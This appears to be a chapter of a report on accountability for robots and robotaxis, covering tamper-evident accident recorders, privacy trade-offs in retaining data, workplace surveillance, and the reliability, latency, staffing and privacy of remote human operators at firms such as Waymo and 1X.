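Cruise left its recording intact, but another company might alter one. The draft standard offers little protection against this. Its checksum, a short code calculated from each entry, reveals accidental damage, but anyone who changes an entry on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match.

A hash chain is harder to falsify. A hash is also a code calculated from data, but each hash in a chain depends on both the new entry and the previous hash. In a simplified version with small numbers, each event has a number, and the new hash is the last two digits of the sum of 7 times the previous hash and 3 times the event's number.

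| Entry | Event | Event's number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner asks for her tablets | 12 | 7 × 0 + 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 |
| 2 | Robot takes the left bottle | 40 | 7 × 36 + 3 × 40 = 372 | 72 |
| 3 | Robot hands over the bottle | 25 | 7 × 72 + 3 × 25 = 579 | 79 |

Suppose the maker later changes entry 2 to "takes the right bottle", which has the number 41. The calculation now gives 375, so the hash should be 75, and the change can be detected because the stored hash is still 72. The maker can replace 72 with 75, but then entry 3 gives 7 × 75 + 75 = 600, and the final hash becomes 00. If an insurer or regulator received the original 79 on the evening of the accident, it can see that someone has rewritten the log. Without that outside copy, the maker could recalculate the whole chain unnoticed.

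With these small numbers, a forger could easily find another event that gives 72. Engineers use functions that produce hashes so long that finding such a match is practically impossible.

The chain can't show that the robot recorded everything. If the robot never stores entry 2, the hash after entry 1 is 7 × 36 + 75 = 327, or 27. The chain then consists of 36 and 27 and passes every check, although it doesn't show which bottle the robot took.

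*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes such a log, built for software agents. The system regularly deposits a hash on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry. It added about 48 millionths of a second per entry, and depositing the hashes for 100,000 entries cost $2.30, so cost is hardly a reason not to keep such a log. But the researchers explicitly don't aim to ensure that the log is complete, and they can't guarantee that new entries are true once an attacker controls the computer that writes them.

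A heartbeat entry, logged at regular intervals, would help a little because a gap would show that the recorder had been off, but it wouldn't show that a working recorder had skipped one decision. A hash chain wouldn't have exposed Cruise's omission either, because the video was genuine and the false document was a report that people wrote.

### Why investigators want what privacy rules delete

Investigators rarely know in advance which data they will need. Understanding the scuffle in Bristol depended on readings from a worker's muscles, which are intimate data about his body. In San Francisco, the important pictures came from a side camera that showed an injured woman's legs. A designer could reasonably have removed either kind of data to protect privacy.

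Data minimisation allows a company to keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose. If investigating any future accident counts as a purpose, the company could justify keeping almost any recording. But a company that must specify the accidents in advance will delete the data that would explain the ones nobody foresaw. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) note in *Accountability Capture* that organisations may be tempted to collect data widely at first and narrow the collection once they understand the system better, which conflicts with data minimisation, purpose limitation and storage limitation.

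Bystanders have an interest in both privacy and evidence. The woman in San Francisco had not agreed to be filmed, and the video shows her being run over. It is also her best evidence of what the robotaxi did, so deleting it to protect her privacy could have harmed her. A machine usually can't ask a bystander whether she wants the recording kept, and she may not know for weeks. After a suspected injury, the sensible default is to preserve the recording, lock it, and give her or her representative a say in who sees it.

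Companies can also use privacy as an excuse to withhold information. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos, some of which showed a trail of blood along the car's path. Cruise told him to bring his phone in instead of posting the material in the usual internal chat, and he believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. Employees also told Quinn Emanuel that the chief executive wanted to show reporters only four seconds of video, partly to spare the public from seeing her injuries. Both concerns may have been sincere, but Cruise could have disclosed the essential fact, that the car had dragged her 20 feet, in one written sentence without releasing any images.

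Accountability can also protect privacy. If an employee watches someone's bathroom footage out of curiosity, the owner can prove it only if the maker logs who opens which file. Cruise's incident database could show which employees had logged in after the crash but not which photographs they had looked at. A log of deletions would let an auditor check whether a maker keeps its promise to erase recordings. These logs create a smaller privacy problem, because they record what the company's staff do.

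### A recorder with a short memory

A recorder can avoid much of the conflict with privacy by deleting detailed data quickly unless something goes wrong. The medicine robot, for example, could store video, sound and joint data in a ten-minute buffer, where new data overwrite the old. When a trigger goes off, the recorder would save the previous five minutes and the next two.

If triggered once a week, the recorder would save about half an hour of data in 30 days, instead of the 240 hours that a robot working eight hours a day would collect. The triggers could include a collision, a fall, a dropped object, an emergency stop, a loss of power and a spoken request from anyone in the room. The recorder would need its own small battery to keep recording through a power failure.

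The triggers should not depend on how the robot classifies an event's severity. Cruise's remote assistance centre had classified the San Francisco crash as a minor collision. If Cruise's cars had saved video only after major collisions, the recording might have been lost. A crude trigger, such as any sudden jolt, saves more harmless scenes but is less likely to fail because of the same error that caused the accident.

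Encryption can keep the maker from browsing the saved clips. The robot locks each clip with a secret key, say 58, and splits the key into two numbers. It picks 83 at random for the maker and gives 75 to an independent investigator. The two numbers add up to 158, and the last two digits are the key. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key, because every key is still possible. Real keys are much longer but can be split in the same way.

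If opening the clip required the maker's half of the key, the maker could block an investigation by losing it. The robot can prevent this by also giving the owner a part and splitting the key separately for each pair, so that any two of the owner, maker and investigator can open the clip. The owner and the maker can then investigate a dropped cup, and the owner and the investigator can proceed without the maker. An injured neighbour would apply to the investigator, who needs only one of the other two to cooperate, voluntarily or under a court order.

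According to Shi and DiFranzo, developers need detailed records, while an outsider may need to know only what action affected her, which organisation is responsible and how to seek redress. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so that an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can open only those three. This works if the operator cooperates, but a court that obtains the key used to derive the separate keys can open every entry in the batch.

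Their log also leaves the time and type of each action unencrypted. That may be harmless for a software agent, but a record of when a home robot visits the medicine cabinet can reveal an illness even if all other details are encrypted. A home robot should therefore encrypt the time and type of each action too.

### A harm noticed six weeks later

This design works for a collision, but not when the robot brings the wrong tablets. Suppose that, after a software update, it brings the woman her husband's heart medicine about once a week. She sometimes feels dizzy and blames her age. Her doctor becomes suspicious six weeks later. Nothing fell or hit anyone, so nothing triggered the recorder to save its data, and it overwrote the record of each mistake within ten minutes.

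A six-week buffer would have kept the evidence, but also 336 hours of video from her home. A better solution is a second, much smaller log that the recorder keeps for longer. For each errand, it could hold the time, the software version and how the robot identified the object it was fetching. The software version would help connect the mistakes to the update. The identification would not help, because the entry would be "evening tablets" whether the bottle was right or wrong.

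The log should therefore include evidence that doesn't come from the network that made the mistake, such as the number from the bottle's barcode. Forty-two barcodes would show the heart medicine on about six evenings. They would also form a record of the couple's medicines, which an insurer might want to buy. This conflict between privacy and accountability is real but manageable if the record stays encrypted on the robot and the robot deletes it after, say, 90 days. A robot that can record the barcode can also check it before handing over the bottle, which would be even better because it would prevent the accident.

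Other harms discovered late have no such remedy. Suppose the robot's arm bumps the neighbour's wrist too lightly to set off a trigger, and three weeks later an X-ray shows a fracture. If the small log also records the peak force on each joint every minute, it may confirm the contact. These peaks reveal far less about the people in the home than the full force data, which might show a tremor. But they wouldn't show whether the neighbour had walked into the arm or the arm had swung into her.

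How long to keep the small log depends on how quickly people notice harm. If half of all harms come to light within a week, and half of the remainder in each week after that, a log kept for 30 days will have been deleted before 5% of harms are noticed, and one kept for 60 days before 0.3% are. The second month adds much less than the first. Real delays probably have a longer tail, since someone may discover only years later that a stranger has seen her in the bath. No retention period short enough to protect privacy will cover every case. When the log is gone, investigators have to rely on other evidence, such as fleet-wide test results or the number of heart tablets left in the husband's bottle.

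### When the record becomes surveillance

Recorders also affect people who never have an accident. Chappidi and colleagues argue that keeping records for accountability changes the work the records describe. They build on Philip Agre's 1993 idea that an organisation has to rearrange an activity before computers can track it. A care home might, for example, require staff to enter a reason each time they press a robot's emergency stop. That would help investigators, but a carer who expects questions about every stop may hesitate before pressing the button.

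The researchers surveyed 100 people from 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. In 47% of cases, respondents reported that their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, while 31% mentioned compliance with laws and regulations. Forty-one per cent reported that their organisation recorded information about users. Twenty-three respondents had seen employees resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed data in bulk to meet their targets and changed them back after the audit.

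The survey does not measure how often this happens with robots, because its respondents came from an online panel, mostly had no more than five years' experience, and worked mainly with ordinary business software. Of the 58 who reported that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive. Still, the survey makes it plausible that employers will find other uses for existing records.

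An accident recorder would also be well suited to monitoring people. The exoskeleton's log could have cleared Paul of pushing a colleague, but his employer could use the same muscle readings to see how hard he works after lunch. At home, a son who pays for his mother's robot might read its log to check whether she gets up late or drinks. If people expect this, they will cover the camera or switch the recorder off, and there will be no record when somebody gets hurt.

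Chappidi and colleagues accept that monitoring employees may be desirable where the stakes are high, as with pilots, and that making companies visible is often the whole purpose of accountability. They don't conclude that organisations should stop keeping records, and one remedy they suggest is a policy that restricts the use of records about employees for surveillance. Aviation sets a precedent by keeping safety evidence separate from blame. According to Winfield and colleagues, companies in safety-critical industries usually do this internally too, keeping what their safety teams collect out of discipline and line management.

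A robot's recorder can't follow that model completely, because an injured person may need the data for a claim. A workable rule would let investigators and injured people use the recordings but forbid employers to use them for pay, discipline or performance reviews. The rule would need an exception for deliberate harm, and somebody other than the employer should decide when it applies, since an employer could call almost any mistake deliberate.

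## Remote human operators: effects on reliability, privacy and accountability

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that every operator of self-driving cars relies on remote human helpers. 1X also plans to sell its home robot NEO with human help for chores it can't yet do. Remote help can complete a task that the machine would otherwise fail, but it also lets a stranger look through the machine's cameras. If an accident happens while someone is helping remotely, that person may have caused it, and a recorder inside the machine captures only part of what happened.

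### Advice, direct control and later review

In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies how they use remote operators. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only offer information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure. The truck follows a suggestion only if its own software finds a safe way to do so. Motional's letter describes a robotaxi that stops and sends an agent its view of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area.

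With direct control, a remote operator moves the machine. Tesla allows this as a last resort, according to its letter, and an operator may take over a robotaxi that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that NEO's operator wears a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot at times the owner has scheduled. 1X writes on its product page, *NEO*, that an expert can "remotely supervise" the robot, which sounds more like advice than direct control.

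Other staff review recordings afterwards. Aurora records each session under the operator's user ID, and Motional turns reviewed plans into training data. Review may help prevent later failures, but it also means that more people see the footage and that someone has to store it.

The line between advice and control is less clear than the companies suggest. Tesla's operators can "nudge" a car a short distance forwards or backwards, which Tesla lists separately from direct driving. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but it has built a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. Waymo says it has used this tool only in training.

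### How much a helper improves reliability

Suppose a home robot completes 80 of 100 errands alone, and a remote operator can fix nine out of ten failures that the robot reports. If it reports all 20 failures, 98 errands succeed. If it detects and reports only half of them, the operator fixes nine and 89 errands succeed. Remote help is therefore most useful when a robot can detect its own failures. A robot that picks up the wrong bottle without detecting the mistake won't request help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that intervention offers little protection if operators learn of a problem too late, or lack the information, time or authority to deal with it.

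Operators also make mistakes. All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote operator gave the car incorrect information.

As an example of a car resisting advice, Waymo describes a robotaxi that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. That car could detect the cyclist, so it had its own reason to wait. But a car that asks for help because it can't interpret a scene may have nothing to check the answer against. The ability to reject advice therefore probably protects better against collisions than against misunderstandings of the traffic rules.

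### Half a second of delay

Remote operators see a delayed image, and their commands take time to reach the machine. In its letter, Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A round trip to a centre abroad therefore takes about half a second.

If someone steered a robot over such a connection while it moved at 1.5 metres per second, slightly faster than NEO's walking speed of 1.4, it would travel

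1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 metres

before any response reached it. That assumes an operator who reacts instantly. One who needs another second to react would raise the distance to 2.25 metres. To keep the distance below ten centimetres with the half-second delay alone, the robot could move no faster than 0.2 metres per second. A remotely controlled robot near people therefore has to move slowly or be able to stop by itself.

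The same delay matters much less for advice to a stationary car. Waymo's agents need a few seconds to answer anyway, and the car remains responsible for avoiding collisions while it waits, so an extra tenth of a second is a weak argument against Waymo's overseas centres. Markey's office considers the longer delay from overseas a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established a dangerous delay for remote advice.

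Lost connections are a bigger problem. The companies generally design their cars to pull over or stop when this happens, which is often reasonable. A home robot that loses its operator while holding a pan or supporting a patient needs a different fallback.

### How many machines one person can help

If each robot needs two interventions an hour and each takes three minutes, a robot uses six minutes of an operator's time per hour. One operator can serve at most

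60 / (2 × 3) = 10 robots.

This leaves no time for breaks and works only if the robots call one after another. When two call at once, one has to wait, and the operator has no spare time to catch up.

With five robots per operator, half of the operator's time is free, but a robot that calls at a random moment has about a 40% chance of finding the operator busy, because the other four robots take up 24 minutes of every hour. If ten operators instead share 50 robots, the average workload is the same, but by the standard formula for call centres only about 4% of calls have to wait.

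That formula assumes that calls are unrelated, but during San Francisco's power cut they had a common cause, and requests piled up. According to Waymo (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If 700 cars needed help at the same moment and each request took 30 seconds to answer, the last cars would wait about five minutes. A company that has plenty of operators on an ordinary day can therefore have far too few in an emergency that affects many cars at once.

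### What the operator can see

Motional gives its agents access only to exterior cameras and sensors, not to images or sound from the cabin. Waymo's agents sometimes check whether a car is occupied or clean, which presumably requires seeing inside. May Mobility says in its letter that it doesn't keep the raw data streamed to operators once a session ends. But it records operators' screens during shifts for training and to improve operations, so it probably keeps some of what they saw.

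Remote operators of a home robot can see inside its owner's home. Bernt Børnich, chief executive of 1X, which makes the home robot NEO, said that "much of the work will be done by teleoperators in the beginning". Owners can mark rooms as off limits and have the robot blur people's faces (DroneXL, 2025). Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale on which NEO works better the more data its owner gives up.

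In *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015) asked 50 people what would worry them about a remotely operated robot at home. Before the survey mentioned privacy, 44% raised it and 36% mentioned harm to people or property. In a second survey, 47 people rated pictures of household objects under four filters. They were most comfortable with "superpixels", which merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour into flat patches, removing print but keeping the outlines of objects. About 59% would let operators see clearer images in some cases, for example if certain objects or rooms stayed hidden.

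18 participants each steered a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, using three views. The clean view showed everything. The obscured view used superpixels with altered colours and removed the colour from the robot's 3D picture. The third view replaced each object with a plain box. Participants had four minutes to put three objects into a container, and then answered quiz questions about what they had seen, such as whether there was any medication or political literature. In a second task, they only had to find out as much as they could.

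The obscured view made no significant difference to the number of objects that participants put away, though they found it slightly harder to use. It made them much worse at answering the quiz after snooping. Some snoopers deliberately pushed objects around to read the labels or held them up to the camera. This doubled their quiz scores with the clean view but brought no significant gain with the two filtered views. The box view was the hardest to work with, although participants improved considerably with practice.

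This is good evidence that an operator can do some jobs without seeing private details. It doesn't show that the filter does not affect performance, because a study of 18 people can miss a moderate loss. The robot also stood behind a barrier in the same room, so there was no long-distance connection, and the researchers did not measure accidental damage. Most importantly, none of the tasks required reading, and an operator choosing between two medicine bottles needs the print that the filter removes.

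Later research has added two qualifications. In online experiments with animated videos of a home robot, people's privacy judgements depended strongly on whether the operator was a stranger or someone close to the resident. So a filter that seems sufficient when a daughter is helping may not satisfy the same person when a company's employee is. In the pixelation experiment by Fan and colleagues, performance dropped sharply once the pixelation reached a certain strength. People may cope better than navigation software, since Butler and colleagues' participants learned to work with very little information.

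### A late request, a filtered image and a contractor

Suppose the medicine robot is already holding out a bottle to the woman with Parkinson's disease when it detects that the bottle might be the wrong one. It calls an operator, who works for a contractor. A privacy filter has removed the print from the label and four other robots are waiting, and the operator approves the delivery. After the accident, the maker points to her approval, the contractor points to the filter, and she says she had no time and couldn't read the label.

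The maker should answer first, because it decided when the robot asks for help, what the operator sees and who employs her. The contractor should answer for training, shifts and staffing, as far as its contract lets it decide them. The operator should answer for what she could see and had time to change. The mistake was partly hers if the label was legible and she didn't look, but blaming her for missing an illegible label would put her in the moral crumple zone. She should also have had the authority to refuse a delivery she couldn't check.

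Contractors already do this work for robotaxis. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of the company's remote workers are in the Philippines (SFist, 2026). In its letter, Waymo adds that about half of them are there, and that it oversees them both through "vendor partners" and directly. Its US staff handle collisions and other complex emergencies. Markey's office objects that the overseas agents need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules and certifies them for each type of request. That training is probably more relevant than a general driving test, but outsiders can't judge how well it works without knowing how often the agents' advice is wrong.

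The companies also respond differently to operators' mistakes. Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification and requires retraining. Aurora investigates what caused the error and may change its tools or procedures. Removing the agent may protect the next passenger, but if an unreadable image caused the mistake, the next agent would face the same problem unless the company also fixed it.

To establish who did what, investigators need to know when the machine requested help, what the operator answered and what the machine then did. They also need the image as it appeared on the operator's screen, which may be less sharp than the original. If the recorder keeps only the original, investigators will judge the operator by details she never saw, such as a label.

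An injured person's claim may also depend on this record. She can use the EU's product liability rules if the robot was defective, but would probably have to prove negligence under national law if it worked as designed and the operator was careless. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) limit the company's liability to the $200 deposit "to the maximum extent legally permitted", but they apply only to the pre-order. Buyers have to accept separate terms of sale later, and an owner would need to check those to see who is responsible for an expert's mistakes.

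### Success rates that include human help

Two robots can have the same success rate even though one needs far more human help. In this invented example, each intervention takes three minutes and always succeeds.

| Out of 100 errands | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 95 | 95 |
| Completed without help | 93 | 60 |
| Completed with help | 2 | 35 |
| Operator's time | 6 minutes | 105 minutes |
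| Completed if the connection fails | 93 | 60 |

Robot B costs more to run, lets a stranger see into the home 35 times and becomes much less useful when the internet is down, but the figure of 95% is the same for both robots. A maker should therefore publish how many tasks its robot completed alone, how many with help, and how long the help took. It should count advice and direct control separately, and include failed interventions.

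Waymo's crash rates cover the whole service, including its remote staff, so they are useful for judging how safe a passenger's ride is. They don't show how well the software would drive without those staff.

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its vehicles need help. Waymo and May Mobility described the figures as confidential business information. Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit on the average time agents spend helping per trip. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or about 106 seconds for each of 400,000 weekly trips. The true average must be lower, since agents are not always busy. The limit can't be used to determine whether cars need help on every trip or on one in twenty.

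Robot makers' videos are often no clearer about whether a person is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten in October. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously, one had a partial label and five had none. The website could not check the tenth, from 1X. The sample is tiny, and a missing label doesn't mean that a person was controlling the robot. But *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), citing WIRED, reports that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of NEO's movements in a demonstration video.

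### Whether remote help is temporary

Companies can object that these problems will disappear as the machines improve. 1X describes NEO as "built for full autonomy" on its product page and expects it to learn from the experts who guide it. Such learning is plausible, since developers can train a model on the corrections people make.

There is little published evidence that machines need less help than before. Waymo writes that improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile, but gives no numbers. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Because these figures are shares of interactions, they show that its cars have become better at this kind of problem relative to others, but not whether they need help less often overall.

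Suppose Motional's cars made 100 requests over some distance in 2022, 90 of them about such obstacles. If that share fell to 6% while the number of other requests stayed at ten, the total would have dropped to about 11. But if the total rose to 2,000, a 6% share would be 120 requests about obstacles, more than before. The second case is unlikely, but we can't rule it out from the percentage alone.

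The number of operators and people on camera can also grow while the rate of help requests per mile falls. A fleet that drives ten times as far and needs help half as often per mile makes five times as many requests. Companies also keep moving into harder conditions. After Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, the company gave remote staff more ways to help as part of its remedy.

Remote human work might even become the product that home robot companies sell. An opinion article in The Robot Report recommends that 1X present NEO as a way for people to work in homes, hotels and care facilities from miles away. Owners who want the laundry done may not mind, but a remote worker would be able to see into their homes through the robot's camera, so they would need protections suited to that arrangement for as long as they kept the robot.

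Even if remote help proves temporary, the people whose homes provide the training recordings already face privacy risks. Companies could support their prediction that it will be temporary by publishing each year the number of requests for help per thousand miles or per hundred chores. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA in March to investigate how the robotaxi and truck companies use remote assistance. NHTSA does not oversee home robots. In the United States they fall under the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can investigate hazards and seek recalls.
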